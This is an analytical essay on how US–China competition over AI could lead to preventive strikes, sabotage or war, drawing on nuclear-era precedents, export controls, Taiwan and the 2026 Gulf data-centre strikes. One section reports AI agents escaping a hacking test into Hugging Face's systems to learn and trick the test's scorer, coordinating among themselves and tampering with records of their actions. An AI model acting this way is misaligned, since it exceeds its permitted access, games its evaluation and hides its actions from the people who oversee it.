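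For an attack to be plausible, leaders would have to believe that the shift was decisive and irrevocable, that it would leave them at the mercy of an enemy committed to their destruction, and that they could stop it without a general war. In that case, Burdette and Demelash write, "they might roll the iron dice". Few governments are likely to hold all these beliefs at once, which is a good argument for Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the risk. However, the beliefs can reinforce each other. A leader who distrusts a rival will find alarming reports about its AI easier to believe, and advisers who favour an attack have a reason to claim that it would stay limited.

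Their finding about monopolies is plausible because a monopolist is also a declining state, which will lose its advantage when others catch up. The state without AGI has more to fear, but the monopolist would know from experience what AGI can do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would be acting on a forecast. The monopolist might also have better means of attack. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. Some American officers favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a large arsenal, but President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950. Early on, the United States had few bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. A state with a monopoly on AGI might face similar obstacles, especially against a rival with nuclear weapons.

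A state might also attack because it feared that its rival would lose control of its AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that a great power might fear being subjugated by a rival with superintelligence, but might also fear that the superintelligence itself would threaten humanity. The rival's promises not to abuse its power would not address the second fear. The potential attacker would want proof that the rival could control its AI, or an agreement to stop development. Such an agreement might be easier to reach, because the rival would be in danger too. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared risks of this kind to a game-theoretic model and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

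### What forms could preventive action take?

In *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Mueller classifies the ways a state might respond to a rival's progress, focusing on preventive action. He considers both a state that sees its rival about to win and one that has already built AGI and faces challenges to its dominance. According to RAND's abstract of the paper, uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to act especially powerful, or it could discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing they don't know.

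In the collection, Mueller also explains how preventive actions differ:

- **The target** may be hardware and its supporting infrastructure, such as chip factories and power supplies. It may also be the AI models themselves, or the people who develop and finance them.
- **The means** range from military strikes, sabotage and assassination to cyberattacks, coercive threats and psychological warfare.
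- **Extremity** is how destructive and outrageous the action is, which largely determines how the victim can respond.
- **Attribution** is how readily and clearly the victim can identify the attacker.

An attacker usually has to choose between doing more damage and being able to deny responsibility. A large missile strike could do great damage, but the victim would know who had launched it. A subtle operation would be easier to deny, but Mueller expects it to achieve less. Governments trying to stop a rival would therefore probably be tempted to start with something small and covert. If that failed or the victim discovered it, they would have to decide whether to escalate in a more hostile atmosphere.

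A state that fears a rival's AGI could instead speed up its own programme, negotiate or steal the technology. Mueller thinks China might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the pioneering work and trying to put the results to better use. Attacking those companies would then destroy research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a privately owned AGI. Poor security at American companies may make an attack less likely because it makes their work easier to copy, though it also gives away much of their lead.

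### What have governments done about rival nuclear programmes?

Nuclear programmes offer the best historical comparison, because governments have often believed that a rival's first bomb would permanently change the balance of power. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, describes how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations debated attacking China's programme. Kennedy was alarmed enough to have his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out in July 1963 whether the Soviet Union would act against it or accept American action, but Nikita Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study then concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. Bombing the known plants might also leave undiscovered ones intact, and would at best delay the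 programme.

Leaders who would never start a war over AI might still use a war that began for other reasons to set back a rival's AI programme. In September 1964, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than attack without provocation. But they also decided that if the United States were already fighting China for some other reason, it should look closely at striking the nuclear sites. China tested its first bomb the following month. The AI equivalent would be an attack on data centres during a war over Taiwan, a possibility Mueller mentions.

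Israel decided differently in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin thought an Iraqi bomb would threaten Israel's existence. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran, and Israel could destroy the reactor in a single raid before it began operating. All four of Burdette and Demelash's variables therefore favoured an attack. But in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret weapons programme. Ending that programme took the Gulf War of 1991 and years of inspections.

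Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, scientists and commanders on 13 June 2025, when Iran was already weak because earlier fighting had damaged its air defences and its ally Hezbollah. The United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The attacks did not settle the dispute, and in March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

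These cases fit the bargaining account fairly well, but they don't prove it. American leaders in 1964 and Israeli leaders in 1981 were both deeply worried, and the main difference seems to have been what they stood to lose by attacking and how well an attack would work. Hostility also mattered. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks on nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000 and found that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, when they had previously fought the other country, when it was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign-policy interests. From the American side, China meets all three conditions, including the first, because the two countries fought each other in Korea.

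### Why is a nuclear-armed rival different?

China in 1964, Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 had no nuclear weapons, and an attack on their nuclear programmes could, in principle, keep them from ever having any. The United States and China already have nuclear arsenals, and destroying every data centre in either country would leave those arsenals intact.

Even a small risk of nuclear war can outweigh the benefit of an attack. In the worked example, attacking is worth 4 to the declining state and waiting is worth 2.8. If the state values nuclear war at minus 10, it should wait if the chance that its attack will lead to one exceeds about 9 per cent. If it values nuclear war at minus 100, that threshold falls to just over 1 per cent, and no general could guarantee that the risk was below that.

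The Soviet Union faced a similar choice over China's nuclear programme in 1969, when China had a small nuclear arsenal and the two countries had fought along their border. That August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. Moscow did not attack, probably because it was discouraged by American disapproval and the size of the Chinese army as well as by China's nuclear weapons.

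Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, particularly if the rival's AI was visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Nuclear deterrence works less well against a leader who believes that waiting also means destruction, because that leader thinks there is nothing left to lose.

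AI programmes are also harder targets than nuclear ones. A bomb programme needs special materials from a few plants, and destroying those plants can delay it for years. AI companies can copy a trained model to another site, and they use much of the same hardware for ordinary commercial work. An AI programme is also unlikely to produce an event as unmistakable as a nuclear test, so an attacker would have to act on an estimate of what a model could do, perhaps before the developers themselves were sure. But frontier training still needs a great deal of compute, so an attack could delay the next model even if copies of the last one survived.

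### Should Washington plan for strikes on Chinese data centres?

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, thinks the United States should at least study the option of attacking a rival's AI programme. His CNAS paper, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), recommends that the government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes accepts that the United States is currently ahead, but thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough. If China was close to AGI, or had reached it first, he thinks the United States should consider diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations and, in extreme cases, military strikes on the data centres involved, possibly even before China had AGI.

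Stokes acknowledges that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries, and that officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war. At an online event in early September, he urged the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such an attack. He also wants the government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal Chinese AGI, but says it has not been organised for that kind of espionage for decades.

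William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objected that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. He considers it extremely reckless to bomb data centres because of how China might use them in the future. The risk of escalation is the most serious objection, but the CNAS report contains others. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and that a state might sometimes be unable to turn it into power at all. If so, Washington would be risking nuclear war to prevent something that might not be decisive. The report also describes China's pursuit of AGI as a messy mixture of approaches and warns that there may be no clear, observable moment when AGI arrives.

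That last point makes it very hard to decide when to strike. The evidence would probably be too weak to justify a war before a breakthrough, and afterwards China might already have moved copies of the model elsewhere. An attack might also have the effect that Braut-Hegghammer found in Iraq, turning a government with mixed priorities into one determined to build AGI in secret.

Stokes's argument applies at least as well to a Chinese attack on the United States. American companies are ahead, so a Chinese official who accepted it would have a more immediate reason to plan strikes on data centres in the United States than American officials have to plan strikes on China. Public discussion in Washington of striking China could also prompt Beijing to disperse its compute and hide its progress, which would leave American intelligence less certain about what China was doing.

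There is still a good case for running the exercise. A president who first heard of the option during a crisis might have only hours to judge claims about Chinese AI that officials could have examined for months. The exercise would be most useful if participants had to say what evidence would justify a strike, how long the strike would delay China and how Beijing would respond. They might well conclude that no available strike was worth the risk.

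## What events could turn the competition into a military crisis?

A government that would never deliberately attack a rival's data centres could still be drawn into a fight that began with something smaller. This might happen in five ways: someone discovers a spying operation, one side cuts off the other's chips or minerals, China puts pressure on Taiwan, an AI system does damage its owner never intended, or automated forces leave leaders too little time to think. The first steps of all five have already happened. But no dispute about AI has yet led two states to fight each other, so the last steps are conjecture, based partly on older crises.

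### A covert operation comes to light

A crisis could begin when an intelligence service breaks into the network of a rival's AI developer, perhaps only to learn how far its work has got. The developer finds the intruder but cannot tell what the intruder wanted, because much of the access needed to copy a model would also allow someone to corrupt or delete it. The developer's government assumes the worst and breaks into the power grid that supplies the other side's data centres, so that it can threaten them in return. The first government discovers this and thinks an attack has begun. Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that even a state that only wants to defend itself has good reasons to break into other states' networks well before a conflict, and that the victims cannot tell what it intends.

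The early steps, such as breaking into a rival's networks, are routine. In February 2024, American agencies warned that a Chinese state hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of US energy, water and transport operators and seemed to be preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it, and the United States did not respond with force. Sabotage has not led directly to war either. Stuxnet, malware that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. After Stuxnet became public in 2010, Iran responded in kind, but fairly mildly. It built up its own hacking forces, and US prosecutors later charged Iranians with attacking American banks' websites.

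Leaders can also leave spying off the agenda when they want something else from a meeting. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during an uproar in Washington over spying allegations involving the chip designer Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the allegations did not come up, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

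There is therefore little reason to expect the discovery of a spy in an AI company to start a war on its own. A discovery in the middle of a military crisis would be more dangerous. Suppose a navy found that someone had tampered with a model it used to track submarines. It could not quickly work out what the tampering would do, so it would have to keep using a suspect model or switch it off when tracking submarines mattered most. Some commanders might then want to act before they lost anything else. There is no public record of such a case.

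### Chips, rare earths and economic pressure

Since 19 November, American export controls have covered much of the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, as well as the chips they buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to close a way around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" here means AI in general.) According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H200 chips, little more than 1 per cent of what Nebius's Finnish data centre can hold. Most shipments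 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

China's foreign ministry called the rule long-arm jurisdiction and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for a return to consultation, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi went ahead with their meeting on the day the rule took effect, but analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the détente.

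China's strongest countermeasure is probably to restrict exports of rare earths, the metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and fighter aircraft. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines. In October it extended the controls and said it would review exports case by case if they were for the most advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 per cent. Each government had found a way to hurt the other, and both backed down quickly. Three weeks after announcing the October controls, China suspended them for a year as part of a truce.

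An embargo will probably lead to fighting only if the victim believes it is running out of time. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States until Washington stopped the sales in the summer of 1941. Its navy had less than two years' supply in reserve, so every month of negotiation left it weaker. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The embargo was not the only cause, since Japan was already fighting in China and had occupied southern Indochina just before the embargo.

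Chips are a poor equivalent of oil because data centres do not use them up. China can keep using the chips it has, makes some of its own, and has discouraged purchases of the H200. Bessent spoke of a "paucity" of Chinese orders for it. Rare earths are a closer match because factories use them up, but the United States can stockpile them and pay for new mines and refineries. Neither embargo would set as firm a deadline for its target as the oil embargo set for Japan.

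The effect of export controls on China's expectations may matter more than their immediate effect. Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders respond to the trade they expect in future, so a state that expects to lose its trade may turn to force while that trade is still healthy. Morrison Foerster describes US chip controls as having expanded "in fits and starts" since October 2022. A Chinese leader could reasonably conclude that access to chips will keep getting worse and that Washington intends to hold China down. Export controls may still be justified because they slow a rival's military AI. But they strengthen two of the beliefs that make a preventive attack more likely: that the other side is hostile and that time favors it. They also give China less to lose if war destroys the factories that make the chips.

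### A crisis over Taiwan

The United States and China might fight over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to computer chips. Beijing claims the island and has not renounced force. Washington sells Taiwan weapons and deliberately leaves open whether it would defend the island. Chips raise the stakes because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the most advanced ones, including those that Nvidia designs for American AI developers.

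A crisis might start with China's coast guard inspecting ships on their way to Taiwan. Insurers would withdraw cover, and TSMC would run short of imported fuel and chemicals. American AI companies would tell the White House that their next data centres would be delayed, perhaps severely. The president would have to decide whether to send warships to escort merchant ships, and a collision or a warning shot could then start the fighting. China has so far rehearsed parts of this without stopping Taiwan's trade. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China fired ballistic missiles into the waters around the island, and its forces have practised a blockade several times since.

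Some Taiwanese and American commentators hope that Taiwan's chip factories act as a "silicon shield", because a war would probably ruin them and both China and the United States need them. An invader would be unlikely to capture the factories intact and keep them running without Dutch, Japanese and American equipment and supplies. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris went further in *Broken Nest* (2021), proposing that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities itself if China invaded.

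Taiwan's chip factories deter a Chinese attack only as long as China can buy what they make. If export controls stop China from using the best chips, it has less reason to spare the factories. A Chinese leader who believed that American companies were close to AGI might even welcome the loss of the factories, since a blockade of Taiwan would interrupt the American supply of compute without an attack on American territory.

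A blockade would be a poor way for China to stop an American programme that was months from AGI. It would stop deliveries of new chips but leave existing ones running, and American companies have far more of those. For the first year or two, it would therefore preserve the American lead in compute. A blockade might make sense if China expected the contest to last a decade and trusted its own factories to catch up.

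TSMC's new factories in Arizona leave the United States with less to lose in a blockade, but also with less reason to resist one. On balance, chips probably make a Taiwan crisis harder to settle once it has begun, but it is unclear whether they make one more likely. In a war, data centres on both sides might well be targets, as they were in the Gulf in March 2026.

### What happened to the data centres in the Gulf?

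The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence institute RUSI. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone came down nearby. Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting, as quoted in Kelvin Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026). *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls the strikes the first documented case of armed forces deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

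The strikes knocked out two of the three "availability zones" in Amazon's UAE region, which are groups of data centres meant to stand in for one another, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banks, businesses and consumers in the region lost services, but there was no global outage like those that faulty software has sometimes caused at AWS. Further attacks damaged the Bahrain sites in March and April, according to the digital rights group SMEX. The lasting damage became clear only in September. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that the Bahrain region was effectively offline and that Amazon could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones. By then, most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies.

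Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Commercial clouds do carry military work. Fortune (2026) cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments and target identification during the strikes on Iran. But The Intercept (2026) found it unclear whether the Amazon sites had any military use or whether attacking them had hindered anyone's forces. Researchers at the legal website Just Security, quoted by Georgia Tech, say US rules generally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on American bases.

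The attacks show that fairly cheap drones can put a large data centre out of action for months. AWS had fences, guards and cameras, which are meant to stop intruders. Its zones in any one region are within 100 kilometres of each other, far enough apart to keep a fire or power cut from affecting them all, but close enough for a salvo of drones to hit several.

The strikes are much weaker evidence about attacks on an AGI programme. They hit general-purpose cloud sites, whose customers could move most of their work to another region. A company training a frontier model might need tens of thousands of chips in one place and have nowhere to move the job. The strikes also don't show whether a state would start a war by hitting data centres, since Iran was already under attack, or how a nuclear power would react to losing some on its own territory, since neither host country has nuclear weapons.

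Countries that want to attract data centres should worry that housing another country's compute may draw them into a war they had little say in. According to Just Security, Iran's bombardment of two host countries, the Emirates and Bahrain, put Iran in an armed conflict with both.

### An accident that looks like an attack

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test of their hacking skills and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an investigation by METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, which concluded that the agents were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. About 700 agents took part, coordinating through a message board they had improvised.

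The intrusion peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and went public on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer and asked whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July, after what ITPro describes as days of speculation about an "external AI agent". The full reports followed on 26 August, more than six weeks after the intrusion. The two companies cooperated throughout, and Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

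Suppose instead that the systems had belonged to a research institute of the Chinese defence ministry. Its investigators would have found hundreds of coordinated intruders using stolen credentials and relaying traffic through other companies' accounts, which looks like the work of an intelligence service. If they had traced the intrusion to OpenAI, they would have noted that the company works for the Pentagon. If Beijing had complained on 17 July, OpenAI and the US government would both have denied responsibility in good faith. Four days later they would have had to retract their denials, and a suspicious government would have seen the admission as a second cover story.

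The best proof of innocence would also have been hard to share. METR and Redwood relied on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, which revealed their goals. American officials might well refuse to give Chinese investigators such a detailed record of an unreleased model's capabilities. If they did share it, Beijing could suspect them of editing it, especially because the agents themselves had tampered with records of their actions.

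Even so, the most likely result would have been an angry protest. Governments often find intruders in their networks, and this intrusion copied data without disabling anything people depend on. An accident that shut down a power grid or blinded a missile-warning system would be far more dangerous, particularly during a confrontation.

In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and Boris Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the operators. Yeltsin waited, and the rocket fell into the sea. The United States showed less restraint after the battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour in February 1898. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, newspapers blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. A 1976 American study concluded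 that the likely cause was a fire in a coal bunker. The explosion was not the only reason for the war, but it made compromise much harder.

Accidents like this also give attackers an excuse. Now that it is known that AI agents can break into a company by themselves, a government caught hacking can blame a runaway test. Victims will invite more attacks if they believe every such story, but rejecting them all will eventually lead them to punish someone for an accident. OpenAI needed a week to find out what its own agents had done, so a channel for reporting incidents would help only if developers also knew what had happened.

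### Machines and decision time

Armed forces use AI to find targets and react faster than the enemy. Because each side has to keep pace with the other, officers begin to approve the software's recommendations without much thought, or let it act alone against drones and missiles. In a crisis, one side's software could misread a movement of ships or a jammed radar and recommend a response, and the other side's software could react to that response. The two sides could exchange fire before their leaders know what is happening.

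AI is already speeding up military targeting. Buzatu (2026) writes in *Bombing Clouds* that AI-assisted systems reportedly helped American forces identify, locate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the work, each could have spent just under half an hour on a target, so the number alone does not prove that the checking was careless. But at this pace people soon become the slowest part of the process, and commanders will be tempted to speed them up. There is no public case of two automated forces triggering each other's responses.

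Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed the leadership. They think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, because these states have the most reason to fear that a first strike would leave nobody able to order retaliation. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version but chose one that left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

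A person can catch a warning system's mistake, as happened on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm. Better software might make such errors rarer, but the remaining alarms would still be hard to judge. Suppose a system examines 1,000 ambiguous events a year and wrongly raises the alarm at one in a thousand. It will produce about one false alarm a year. If a real attack comes once in a century, about 99 out of 100 alarms will be false, and the duty officer will still have to identify the real one.

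AI could also give leaders more time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China. If software cut the time needed to check a warning from ten minutes to two, the president would have eight more minutes to think. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, adds that a system trained on the past, in which wars are rare, would seldom report that one was starting. But its designers would fear a missed attack more than a false alarm, and could set it to raise an alarm on weaker evidence. In CSIS's 2023 crisis games, a rival's level of AI made no measurable difference to the strategies of 29 experienced players, but those players were making decisions at human speed.

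Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not start major military action without a human being involved, according to Bessent. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These promises are useful and easy to keep, because neither government seems to want a machine to start a war. But the scope of the Shenzhen agreement is unclear. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" but ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions". An automated exchange would probably start with something minor, such as a drone firing on another drone. Even the broader wording might allow an officer to approve each target after glancing at it for a few seconds.

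### How do the five routes compare?

| Route | Warning time | Ease of attribution | Room for leaders to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert operation discovered | Usually weeks or months | Slow, and seldom certain | Wide, since the victim can keep the discovery quiet |
| Economic coercion | Months | Easy, because governments publish their controls | Wide, though public threats make retreat embarrassing |
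| Taiwan | Days to months | Easy for a blockade, harder for a collision at sea | Narrow once forces are at sea |
| AI accident | None | The source may be traceable, but the intention is hard to prove | Depends on how soon the owner finds out and admits it |
| Military automation | Minutes | Often clear who fired, but not whether a person decided to | Very narrow |

Of the five events, a Taiwan crisis is the most likely to end in a large war, because both governments have forces ready to fight there and neither could easily accept defeat. It would probably also come with some warning. Economic pressure and spying give governments plenty of time to reconsider, and so far governments have used that time. These activities do most of their harm before a crisis begins, by making each side more willing to believe the worst of the other.

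Accidents and automation are less likely to start a war in quiet times, but they are very hard to manage in a crisis. The most dangerous case is therefore probably an accident or automated action during an existing crisis. If agents like OpenAI's had broken into a Chinese military network during a blockade of Taiwan, Chinese commanders might have had an hour to decide whether it was the first move of an American attack, whereas OpenAI did not know for a week that the agents were its own.

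## Can the threat of sabotage deter a bid for superintelligence?

A tampered model could start a crisis, but Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could also keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and reason that if every state expects its rivals to disable any project that could give it sole dominance in AI, no state should think such a project worth starting.

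The threat of sabotage would probably make a bid for superintelligence slower and more expensive, but it is much less likely to prevent one. Rivals cannot reliably tell when a project has become dangerous, and a state that gives up its bid may be no better off than one whose bid fails.

### What did they propose?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the fear that a rival's superintelligence would either dominate other states or escape control. They expect governments to act before finding out which would happen. Oscar Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates their forecast from their advice. They predict that states will sabotage threatening projects whatever anyone recommends, and they advise governments to make this situation as stable as they can.

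The trigger for sabotage is a "destabilizing" AI project. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a recursion would produce an intelligence explosion.

A government that suspected a rival of pursuing a recursion would escalate in steps, starting with espionage to find out what the rival was doing. *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis's essay in a series by individual researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the later steps. They run from covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down.

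Several measures are meant to keep sabotage from escalating into war. Governments would discuss in advance which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would put data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and agree on inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services. They would also refrain from hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout. This last measure is unusual because a state would be deliberately leaving one of its most valuable industries exposed.

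MAIM is one of three parts of the strategy, along with nonproliferation, which would keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which would keep the United States strong, for example by making more chips at home. A state could therefore compete hard in AI as long as it did not try to leave everyone else behind. But nonproliferation and MAIM make conflicting demands on AI companies' security. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM should not want the companies to reach "cybersecurity level 5", the standard meant to keep out the most capable states. They would have to stop criminals from stealing their models while leaving Chinese intelligence a way in, which would be hard even if they were willing to try.

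### How does MAIM differ from nuclear deterrence?

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side lets the other keep its missiles because whoever attacked would suffer a devastating reply. A state would carry out MAIM's threat much earlier, by disabling its rival's project before the project had produced a weapon.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make MAD work. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, enough weapons survive to retaliate, and the retaliation gets through. The weapons also stay inert until someone fires them, and both sides understand all this. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of these features: an unmistakable trigger, visibility, attribution and shared understanding. They doubt that it has the other three.

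Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test because MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so it needs no force that can survive a first strike. It does not depend on attribution either, since sabotage can ruin a project whether or not the owner learns who did it. They compare such sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and call it pre-emptive, although strictly speaking it is preventive.

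This reply answers the point about surviving forces but is less successful on attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, mild sabotage on the ladder to show a rival that others are becoming alarmed. But a developer whose training run fails for no obvious reason may blame a software bug or the wrong country, and either way its government will not know whom to negotiate with.

The reply also makes MAIM's other weaknesses more serious. A government that plans to disable a project must act on a prediction, whereas one that plans to retaliate can wait until it is certain. Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully. MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first, which is the opposite of crisis stability.

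### Is there a clear red line?

Wildeford and Delaney expect "salami slicing", in which a state approaches the forbidden act in steps too small to justify a response. Research automation seems well suited to this tactic. At OpenAI, agents already work more hours than people, though people still set the priorities. Suppose a laboratory's agents did 80 per cent of its research in March, 90 per cent in June and 97 per cent in September, while a few people approved a plan each month. The research would still not be fully autonomous, so the laboratory could truthfully deny having crossed a line set at full autonomy.

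Hendrycks and Khoja answer that thousands of AI systems designing their successors without human help would be specific enough to recognise, and that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never published the threshold, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that no rule states exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia is more careful than it would be if NATO countries never fired.

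They are right that a vague threat can deter, but the examples do not answer the salami-slicing objection. Both sides can recognise a blackout or an intruding aircraft when it happens, but not the last few percentage points of automation inside a private company.

Abecassis also objects that AI capabilities advance together. A model built to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so any line drawn short of the recursion itself would catch ordinary products. He recommends accepting this and drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Foreign governments could monitor those more easily and would have years to respond. But the regime would hold back advanced AI altogether, including its benefits.

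Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier lines with wider safety margins, once inspections made them enforceable, so the two sides are fairly close here. But a threat to enforce an earlier line is harder to believe. A president might conceivably bomb a data centre to stop an intelligence explosion, but would hardly bomb one to stop a rival from installing more chips than an agreement allowed.

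### Could a rival see the line being crossed?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks MAIM's main weakness is the difficulty of observing a rival's progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, the magazine Hendrycks edits, he argues that chips, compute and data centres are poor measures of progress. Better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers.

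Arnold points to other problems that make this worse. Progress may come in bursts too quick for inspectors or spies to follow. Work spread over many laboratories and sites would stretch any intelligence service, and American services would find it harder to penetrate Chinese companies than Chinese services find it to penetrate American ones. A spy who can find out how far a rival has progressed can often steal the work too, so the rival has good reason to treat observation as an attack. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists "threshold observability" among the first and most obvious limits of the nuclear analogy.

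Anthropic let METR's team see internal data and interview staff for its assessment, but the team's estimates of the acceleration still varied widely. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement from intercepted messages and a few informants, possibly while the company was trying to deceive it. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to spread false information that makes it look further behind than it is.

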